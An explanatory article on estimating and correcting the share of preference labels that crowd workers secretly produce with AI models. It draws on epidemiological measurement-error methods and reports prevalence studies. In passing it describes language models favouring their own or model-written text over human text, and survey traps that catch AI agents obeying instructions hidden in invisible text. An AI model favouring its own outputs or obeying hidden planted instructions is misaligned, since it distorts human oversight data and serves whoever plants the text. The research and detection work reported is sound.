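# Correcting human feedback data for undetected machine-generated labels

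## Human feedback data and the measurement problem

Human feedback data are records of people's judgements about the outputs of AI systems. A developer shows a person a prompt and one or more responses from a model, asks which response is better or how good a response is, and stores the answer as a label. Developers use large collections of these labels to train models to give responses that people like, and to find out which of two models people prefer. Both uses assume that a person made each judgement, but some workers now hand the task to an AI model. The result is a *machine-made label*, a label produced by an AI model but recorded as a person's judgement, and it looks exactly like the other labels in the dataset. Estimating how many of these labels there are, and correcting a result for them, is a problem of measurement error, which epidemiologists have worked on for decades.

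### Comparisons and ratings

The usual task is a pairwise comparison, in which a labeller reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one, sometimes on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work but reduced each answer to A or B before training. The alternative is a rating, in which the labeller scores a single response, say from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. The least informative form of feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which Lambert describes as a single bit in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course.

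To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn a pile of choices into a number for each response. A *reward model* does this. It is a model, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

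Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula, which has no term for who made each choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on score differences and calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons".

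In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on comparisons and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty usually keeps the adjusted model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so a wrong label distorts its training much as it would distort a reward model's.

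Evaluation uses the same comparisons in a simpler calculation. A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judges choose its response over a rival's. Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two models and may declare a tie, builds its rankings from such judgements. According to Lambert's lecture, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of offering such tests to companies.

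### How machine-made labels get in

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which reports on people who lost this kind of work because they let an AI do it. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which supplies some of the workforce, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone from a project once it has confirmed a case. One person who admitted to using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

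The most useful detail for counting machine-made labels is that reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, are told not to use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable". They must judge the overall pattern of a person's work, and they must not tell the person what made them suspicious, since that would make the next case easier to hide. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text, and very fast completion.

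These accounts are not enough to estimate the share of labels that are machine-made. One contractor spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands, and dismissals include only the workers whom a reviewer noticed. Dismissing a worker also doesn't by itself correct the labels they have already delivered. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst response on purpose. Those labels are bad too, but they don't count as machine-made because a person chose them, and a method that looks for traces of AI may well miss them.

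There is a clear financial incentive to pass off machine-generated labels as human. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. Developers also use the cheaper labels openly. Many popular preference datasets consist of declared AI judgements, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Buyers of human labels accept the noise to get the low bias, so when machine-generated labels are undeclared, they get the opposite without knowing it.

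Contamination can make a dataset look better, because labels from AI models tend to agree with one another. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn against treating agreement as proof of quality, because annotators may all misread the task in the same way. Labellers who all consult the same chatbot may also agree without being right.

Machine-generated labels can stay in the data even after someone detects them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about free-text answers from online workers. Earlier studies cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) put AI use among such workers at between a fifth and nearly a half. Of the 44 respondents who had seen AI-written answers in their own data, 57% had excluded them and 27% had kept them but flagged them. About 14% had kept them with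 no special treatment, so later users of those datasets have no way of telling that AI-written answers are included.

### A survey with an imperfect test

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is using only an imperfect test. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
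| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The test flags 170 of the 1,000 people, so a naive count puts the disease rate at 17% when the true figure is 10%. There are so many healthy people that a 10% error rate among them produces 90 false positives, more than the 80 true positives.

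The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 810 of 830, or 98%. Both values depend on how common the disease is in the population. If 300 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would flag 240 of them and 70 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would rise to 77%.

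The same reasoning applies to feedback data, with machine-made labels in place of ill people and a detector in place of the test. A *detector* is any procedure that flags labels or labellers as probably machine-assisted, from keystroke logs to scores for agreement with other workers. The *contamination share*, written π, is the fraction of labels in a dataset that are machine-made. With the error rates in the table and one label in ten machine-made, more than half of the flagged labels would be honest human work, so a flag is a poor basis for dismissing anyone. An analyst who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can still use it to estimate π, working back from the 17% of labels flagged to the 10% that are machine-made. Instructing reviewers not to trust detection tools on individual cases therefore does not rule out using those tools to estimate π.

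The error rates usually come from a *validation study*, in which researchers apply the imperfect test and a *gold standard*, the best available measurement, to the same people and treat the gold standard as the truth. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, distinguish internal validation data, which come from the study itself, from external data, which come from elsewhere, and note that researchers often have neither. They cite a review of 565 medical studies in which only 44% mentioned measurement error, and 7% of those investigated it or corrected for it.

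For feedback data, the gold standard is a *validation subsample*, a part of the data for which the developer collects labels under supervision and so knows that people made them. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotation teams often treat expert labels as the gold standard, and that some questions may have no single true answer. Supervised labels can still serve as the standard for such questions if the developer wants to know how often people prefer A, because they record choices that people really made. This works only if the supervised labellers resemble the ordinary ones and supervision does not change how they choose.

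It also matters whether errors fall evenly. Error is *nondifferential* when its rate does not depend on the other quantities in the analysis, such as which system a labeller is judging, and *differential* when it does. Suppose that people would choose system X over a common rival in 60 of 100 comparisons, and system Y over the same rival in 50. If a fifth of the choices are recorded backwards for both systems, X drops to 56 wins (48 of its 60 wins are recorded correctly, and 8 of its 40 losses are recorded as wins) while Y stays at 50. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but X still leads. If instead a fifth of Y's losses are recorded as wins and all its wins are recorded correctly, while the errors on X stay the same, Y rises to 60 and overtakes X, which has 56.

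The effect of nondifferential error also depends on which variable carries the error, whether errors in several variables are correlated, and the type of analysis. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues therefore call it a common misconception that such error can only weaken a result. Differential error is a particular concern in feedback data. Lambert cites work in which language models rated their own responses above those of other models. If labellers consult a model from the same family as system Y, the errors will probably favour Y.

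### Why a click is hard to check

A reviewer who suspects that a written answer is machine-generated can at least examine the text. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned an AI-like style (64%), overly fluent or generic wording (43%), close similarity between workers' answers (32%), and stray formatting marks (32%). But *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites a study in which human raters were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written text.

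Existing detectors mostly look for statistical differences in writing, but a multiple-choice answer contains no writing to analyze. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. A single click is also weak evidence of whether a label is machine-made. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the labels are machine-made, and that in comparisons of a certain kind people choose A 60% of the time and AI models choose it 70% of the time. The chance that a label is machine-made is then 20% before anyone looks at the click, 23% after a click on A, and 16% after a click on B.

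A reviewer also cannot easily detect a machine-generated preference label by checking whether it is wrong. A manager who pays people to identify plants in photographs can include a few pictures whose species an expert has already identified. With preferences, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "two reasonable annotators may disagree". Test questions with an obvious answer will expose random clicking, but a good AI model should pass most of them. The remaining evidence is the time a worker took, any text copied to another window, and whether the worker's choices track an AI model's across hundreds of comparisons.

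### Two separate errors

For any label in a contaminated dataset, the developer may not know who or what made it, or what the worker would have chosen on their own. Zhang and colleagues model crowdsourced work in a way that separates these two unknowns. A worker can form a judgement by careful thought, can get an answer from an AI model with little effort, and submits a report that may depend on either or both. The buyer of the labels sees only the report.

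Identifying the machine-made labels would not recover the human judgements they replaced. If a perfect detector found 200 machine-made labels among 1,000, the developer could delete them, but the remaining 800 would represent the whole set only if workers' use of AI was unrelated to what they would have chosen. If workers used AI mainly for long technical responses, the remaining labels would come mostly from short and easy ones, and people's preferences about the rest would still be missing. If AI models always chose what the worker would have chosen, authorship would not affect the win rate. The error in the win rate depends on the share of machine-made labels and on how much machine choices differ from human ones, and this relation can be written exactly as a short mixture equation.

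Some labels are hard to classify as human or machine-made. For example, a labeller may choose A, ask a chatbot, and switch to B. Zhang and colleagues treat copying the AI's answer on some or all tasks as the common form of cheating. They consider elaborate blends of one's own judgement with the AI's impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. That is plausible for someone rushing through the tasks, but less obviously true of a conscientious labeller who wants a second opinion.

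Some of the missing information is also easier for a developer to get than the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose approximating the AI's answer by asking a popular model the same question, which costs almost nothing. The developer cannot approximate the worker's own choice this way, and often the worker never made one. To learn what people prefer in those comparisons, the developer has to ask people again, under conditions that prevent them from passing the question to an AI.

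## Deciding what to estimate and writing down the error model

Before correcting a dataset, a developer has to decide what its labels should measure, because the same machine-generated label can be an error for one purpose and an improvement for another. Once the developer has decided, a short equation gives the size of the error.

### Three possible targets

Researchers can use comparisons between responses A and B to estimate which response people prefer when they judge for themselves, which one they prefer when an AI model helps them, or which one is correct by a standard that does not depend on the judge. Factual accuracy is the clearest such standard.

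If the target is a correct answer, contamination can improve the data. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers without AI help judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI model with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly. If that model had secretly produced a fifth of the workers' labels, the share of correct labels would have risen to 77.6%. That would have helped a developer who wanted accurate fact-checks, but one who wanted to know how often readers misjudge such sentences would have got 22.4% instead of the true 24.9%. The AI's advantage also depends on the workers, since unaided workers reached 82.7% after practice.

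An AI model cannot have this kind of advantage when the target is what people prefer. It may predict people's choices well, but its predictions are judged against those choices. Jain and colleagues likewise describe human preferences as an area where people are more accurate than AI by definition.

Preference with AI help is a reasonable target if the eventual users will also have such help, or if the responses are too long for anyone to judge alone. Workers' answers will then depend on the kind of help they get. Jain and colleagues showed workers different parts of an AI's output for the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Search results and quoted evidence raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Workers who saw the verdict with the AI's reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided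 workers on the sentences the AI got wrong. So a developer who wants assisted preferences has to choose the model and what it displays, which isn't possible when workers secretly use chatbots of their own choosing.

The choice of target also depends on why the developer asks people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about a community's views, or have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. If labellers are extending the designers' judgement, a machine-made label does no harm when it matches what the designers would have said. If they are supplying evidence about a community's views, only the totals need to be right, and a statistical correction can achieve that. If they have authority to decide, that authority comes from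 who they are, on Coyne's account. A machine-made label would then be a defect even if it matched the vote it replaced, and correcting the totals would not fix it.

The wording of the task often indicates the target. Among Coyne's examples, asking which output best fits company policy points to the designers' judgement, while asking whether most people would find an output offensive points to the community's. A win rate usually represents what people prefer when they judge for themselves, and the calculations below use that as the target.

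### The mixture equation

The problem involves the contamination share, π, and three rates. The *human preference rate*, g, is how often people judging for themselves would choose a given option. The *machine preference rate*, m, is how often the AI models that labellers use choose it. The *observed rate*, q, is how often the option is chosen in the recorded data.

As a running example with invented numbers, suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of system A with system B, each with one label. People would choose A 55% of the time, AI models would choose it 80% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are machine-generated.

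| Origin of the labels | Labels | Choices of A | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 4,400 | 55% |
| AI models | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| All recorded labels | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

The developer sees only the bottom row. The observed rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by the number of labels of each kind:

$$q = (1-\pi)g + \pi m = 0.80 \times 0.55 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.60$$

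Subtracting g from both sides gives the bias, which is the difference between the observed rate and the one the developer wants:

$$q - g = \pi(m-g) = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

Solving for g gives the correction:

$$g = \frac{q-\pi m}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.60-0.16}{0.80} = 0.55$$

The correction subtracts the 1,600 machine choices of A from the 6,000 recorded ones and divides the remaining 4,400 by the 8,000 human labels. It requires knowing how many labels are machine-made and how often they favour A, but not which ones they are.

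Machine-made labels cause no bias if AI models choose A exactly as often as people do, however many labels they produce. Otherwise, contamination pulls the observed rate towards m, the rate at which AI models choose A. Random clicking would pull it towards 50% and make the systems look more alike, but here the machine-made labels double A's lead over B from ten points to twenty. If AI models chose A only 30% of the time, the same amount of contamination would make A and B appear exactly tied.

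The recorded data supply only q. A developer can approximate m by having popular AI models judge the same comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but estimating π requires a detector or some other source of evidence. If m is unknown, the analyst can only bound g.

### When people and AI models choose alike

The bias is proportional to the gap between m and g, so a developer could ignore it if the gap were small enough. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) offers the best support for the idea that the gap is this small. The paper uses classification tasks from 14 published political-science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all PhD students, applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task, and 165 online workers labelled smaller samples.

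The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the seven tasks where the authors agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the language models except the oldest had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the authors' alpha with each other was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The online workers agreed with the authors less than the models did.

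Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unclear texts and unclear rules. On the seven better tasks, the models matched one author on about 89% of texts when the other two authors agreed, and on about 66% when they did not. Rewriting the rules for one task raised agreement among the authors from about 0.27 to 0.64. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found something similar for 200 supportive conversations in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Experts' median agreement, on a different chance-corrected scale, was 0.58 with each other and 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowd workers were less reliable than the models.

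The aim in work of this kind is to apply a rule properly, and the models do that about as well as careful people and better than crowd workers, so a developer could reasonably leave machine-made labels uncorrected. That conclusion is harder to extend to preferences, which neither study tested. If the aim were to learn how crowd workers themselves perceive empathy, for example, labels closer to the experts' would be less accurate.

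Agreement also sets only an upper limit on the gap between m and g. If a model and a person disagree on 11% of items, their rates of choosing A can differ by at most 11 points, and they differ by that much only if every disagreement goes the same way. If they disagree on 34%, the limit is 34 points, which at π = 0.20 would allow a bias of almost seven points. The gap could also be zero, if the disagreements cancel out. Many preference comparisons are probably like the texts the authors disagreed on, because reasonable people often disagree about which response is better.

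There is direct evidence that disagreements between models and people do not always cancel out. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models and people choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. The people did not know which was which. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), people chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, while the five models chose them between 77% and 95% of the time. If a fifth of the supposedly human labels came from such models, the observed rate would rise from 36% to between 44% and 48%.

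Most feedback data compare two models' responses, so the gap there may be much smaller. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) comes closer to that case, with long answers that cite sources. AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's, but the pattern varied between datasets. Citations sometimes influenced people and AI judges similarly, and sometimes the AI judges seemed to respond to superficial features such as length. A developer therefore has to measure m on the comparisons in question rather than borrow it from another dataset.

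Żatuchin's reanalysis is also relevant to the concern that labellers' chatbots will favour text from related models. After accounting for the preferences that all five models shared, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The same test on another published dataset gave 14.8 points, but there a model's own text also restated its existing beliefs. Even without such favouritism, contamination would benefit a system whose responses had more of the style that AI models prefer.

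### Labels made with partial help

The mixture equation treats every label as either human or machine-made, but a labeller may read an AI's suggestion before deciding, and the suggestion can strongly affect the label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers tagged each of 200 quotations about health and vaccines. The workers' majority votes included 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The number of quotations tagged as describing a decision based on data rose from 4 to 19.

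These labels would also be misleading as an answer key. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed tags and wrongly added ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

Overall accuracy may hide how people's answers change when they see AI suggestions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The accuracy of three-person majorities barely moved when people saw suggested answers from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish cause, but it fits with people accepting wrong suggestions that they would otherwise have avoided. Effort may be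 one reason, since people in an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) corrected fewer wrong AI labels when they had to supply the right label themselves.

One way to fit partial help into the equation is to count how often the AI's answer decides the label. Suppose that labellers consult an AI on 40% of comparisons. In half of those cases they submit its answer regardless of their own preference, and in the other half they submit their own choice. The observed rate is the same as if a fifth of the labels were machine-made, because 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. In the correction, π must be the share of labels that the AI decided, which can be much smaller than the share for which labellers consulted it. An analyst who used 0.40 in the running example would get (0.60 − 0.32) / 0.60 = 0.47 and wrongly conclude that people prefer B. The choice of detector therefore matters, because a log of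 window switches records consultations whether or not the AI's answer decided the label.

The shortcut fails if labellers follow some suggestions more readily than others, for example if they accept an AI's answer when it favours the longer response and ignore it otherwise. It also fails if the AI supplies evidence that changes how people judge, so that they neither copy its answer nor choose as they would have alone. Assisted labels then need their own term:

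$$q = (1-\pi-s)g + \pi m + sh$$

Here s is the share of labels made with AI help, and h is how often people choose A when they have that help. To estimate h, a developer would have to collect labels from people using the same kind of help.

### When workers use AI on harder comparisons

The correction recovers how often people chose A on the comparisons they judged themselves. This rate equals g only if people would have chosen A equally often on the comparisons they left to an AI.

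This assumption could easily fail when tasks vary in difficulty. In one of three experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants could use a chatbot for short tasks, and they used it for 57% of the harder versions and 38% of the easier ones. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that people relied more on algorithmic advice, relative to advice from other people, as problems became harder. Neither study looked at paid preference labelling where AI is forbidden, but a labeller with two long technical responses to read has the same reason to use AI.

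To see the effect, split the running example into 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard comparisons. People choose A in 65% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, so g is still 0.55. Workers hand 10% of the easy comparisons and 30% of the hard ones to an AI, so π is still 0.20. The AI models choose A 80% of the time in both groups.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4,500 | 3,500 | 8,000 |
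| Human choices of A | 2,925 | 1,575 | 4,500 |
| Machine-made labels | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Machine choices of A | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Observed rate for A | 66.5% | 55.5% | 61.0% |

The correction now gives (0.61 − 0.16) / 0.80 = 0.5625, which is 1.25 percentage points too high. Deleting every machine-made label would give the same result. If AI use were only 1.5 times as common on hard comparisons as on easy ones, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the error would shrink to half a percentage point.

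The machine preference rate can vary with difficulty too. If the AI models chose A in 70% of easy comparisons and 90% of hard ones, a developer who ran them on the whole dataset would still measure m as 0.80. Among the machine-made labels, which are mostly on hard comparisons, the rate would be 0.85. The observed rate would then be 0.62, and the correction would give 0.575, which removes only 4.5 of the 7 points of bias.

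The developer can fix this by applying the correction separately to easy and hard comparisons, then averaging the results in proportion to the number of comparisons in each group. In the table this gives exactly 65% and 45%, or 55% overall. This requires a contamination share for each group and a way to sort comparisons by difficulty, perhaps by response length or by disagreement among AI models. In the higher-agreement tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied, models disagreed far more on texts that divided people. An index of model disagreement, which runs from 0 to 0.5, rose from 0.075 to 0.250 on those texts. No one has shown that model disagreement also predicts where labellers use AI.

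### Sample size and correlated labels

Collecting more labels in the same way does not reduce the bias. It reduces only random sampling error, which the usual 95% confidence interval reflects. If the observed rate is 0.60 and the labels are independent, the interval narrows as follows:

| Labels | 95% interval for the rate | Contains the true 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.504 to 0.696 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.570 to 0.630 | No |
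| 10,000 | 0.590 to 0.610 | No |
| 100,000 | 0.597 to 0.603 | No |

A large study would give a precise but wrong estimate of how much people prefer A, whereas a small one would leave the developer appropriately unsure whether the margin is wide or narrow.

These intervals are also too narrow if labels come in groups whose members resemble each other. The *design effect* is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation, which Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

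$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Here k is the number of labels in each group and ρ is the correlation between labels in the same group. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 makes the interval twice as wide.

Machine-made labels can have correlated errors when several workers judge the same comparison and all consult AI models, because their labels share the models' mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors on a language-inference task. By Kish's formula, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. On a pairwise preference task, they carried as much as 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe case, with ten AI judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

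Repeated ratings from a single model add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. All these studies used declared AI judges, and their results apply to hidden ones to the extent that workers pass on the model's answers unchanged.

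The second kind of group consists of all the labels from one worker, and it matters even if each comparison has a single label. AI use tends to persist: in another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just completed two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% of those who had started without it. Suppose that 50 workers each supply 200 labels in the running example, close to the average of 180 per labeller in a preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. A worker has a one-in-five chance of being someone who uses AI for everything, and the others never use it. The correlation within a worker's labels is then the variance between workers divided by the total variance:

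$$\rho = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(m-g)^2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{0.01}{0.24} \approx 0.042$$

With 200 labels per worker, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.042, or about 9.3. The 10,000 labels carry only as much information as about 1,080 independent ones, and the 95% interval widens from 0.590–0.610 to 0.571–0.629 because the number of AI users among the 50 workers varies partly by chance. The expected observed rate would be 0.585 in a sample with seven AI users and 0.615 in one with 13.

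In practice the developer doesn't know who used AI, but can still allow for the grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations whose questions come in related groups, and the same method works with workers as the groups. For a win rate it amounts to:

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{workers}}(a - tq)^2}$$

Here n is the number of labels in the dataset. For each worker, t is the number of labels supplied and a is the number that favour A, so tq is the number that would favour A at the observed rate. The sum is large if some workers favour A much more often than others. In the running example, this calculation should give an interval close to the wider one above, which still excludes the true rate of 0.55 because allowing for clustering changes the interval's width but leaves its centre at 0.60.

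## How common machine-made responses are

The running example assumes that a fifth of the labels are machine-made. Published estimates of AI use among online workers range from about 1% to more than 80%. Nearly all come from surveys and writing tasks on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), websites where researchers pay people to take part in studies. None of the studies cited here measures how often contracted raters submit an AI model's preference as their own. The figures can still help an analyst judge which values of π are plausible, provided the analyst knows what each one counts.

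### Early estimates from writing tasks

The first figures date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for AI models. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before such models existed and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The classifier judged 33.3% of the new summaries more likely than not to be AI-written. Correcting for its error rates raised the estimate to 35.4% (95% interval 27.8% to 43.0%). The classifier had no information about pasting, yet it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and only 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting actual AI use. The team's slightly earlier estimate for MTurk, which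 *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites, was 33% to 46%.

About a third of roughly 800 Prolific participants told Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently, so the share of answers involving AI must have been well below a third. The most common reason was wanting help expressing their thoughts, and many users said they used AI when the instructions were unclear.

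A higher figure, 45%, comes from a pilot study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, reported by Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. It is the share of Prolific participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question. The first version of the paper described up to 45% of submissions as evidently AI-mediated, although a box in it presented the pilot as an illustration, not as a new empirical finding. In the published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), they write that the copying and pasting suggests potential cases of AI use, and that many of these responses seemed AI-generated. They do not say how many, and people also copy and paste for other reasons. In the surveys for *A Penny for Your Prompts*,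 30.7% of participants did so at least once, and Xu and Malkin, who ran the surveys, did not treat a single instance as evidence of AI use.

### Keystrokes and differences between platforms

Recording every keystroke allows a stricter check. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked by hand whether the keystrokes could have produced the answer. About 9% had submitted answers consistent with help from AI or from someone else, despite measures to deter this. The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, possibly because some used internet proxies, which can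 make several users appear to be in the same place.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged people who copied question text and pasted in outside text, people who pasted at least once per open-ended question, and people who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The Prolific figure is based on only four flagged people, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 19%. Chance cannot explain the gap between the platforms, but AI use may not explain all of it. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together, and Xu and Malkin suspect that some people reported using AI only because they were clicking answers at random.

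Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for a more extreme form of outsourcing, in which an AI agent completes the whole survey. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. These included checks for unnatural typing and for obedience to instructions in transparent text, which software can read and people cannot see. The share of respondents who failed at least one test was as follows:

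| Group | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. People can also fail on any platform because they look up or paste in answers, which the researchers could prevent only in person.

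### Chat histories and the concentration of AI use

These detectors all infer AI use from traces it leaves in a survey. In October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues reported on AI use they observed directly, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They used an AI classifier to label whether ChatGPT had supplied part of a response in each exchange that took place during a submission.

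It had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, with a 95% interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. The classifier agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 submissions. It cannot have missed much ChatGPT use, because the workers sent ChatGPT any message during only 1.76% of submissions. The larger uncertainty is about other chatbots. More than three-quarters of the workers also used one of those, and the researchers did not collect those histories, so the true rate could be higher. The rate among all Prolific workers could also be lower, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user and only about 63% of Prolific workers are.

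Most of these workers had used AI on a study, but few did so regularly. While 68.4% had used ChatGPT at least once, only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64.1% of all assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate falls to 0.40%. These figures imply that even the heaviest users had help on only about 5.5% of their submissions. The AI users in the running example, by contrast, use AI for everything. But a Prolific worker moves between hundreds of unrelated studies, whereas someone who finds that a chatbot can handle one kind of comparison may use it for weeks of identical work.

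Because heavy AI use is concentrated among a few workers, a platform's average is also a poor guide to any one dataset. A developer who picked 20 workers at random from this group would have about a one-in-three chance of getting none of the 21 heaviest users, but could also get several. Payment records would not identify them, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Even when the instructions had explicitly forbidden AI, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions on which they made a payment decision.

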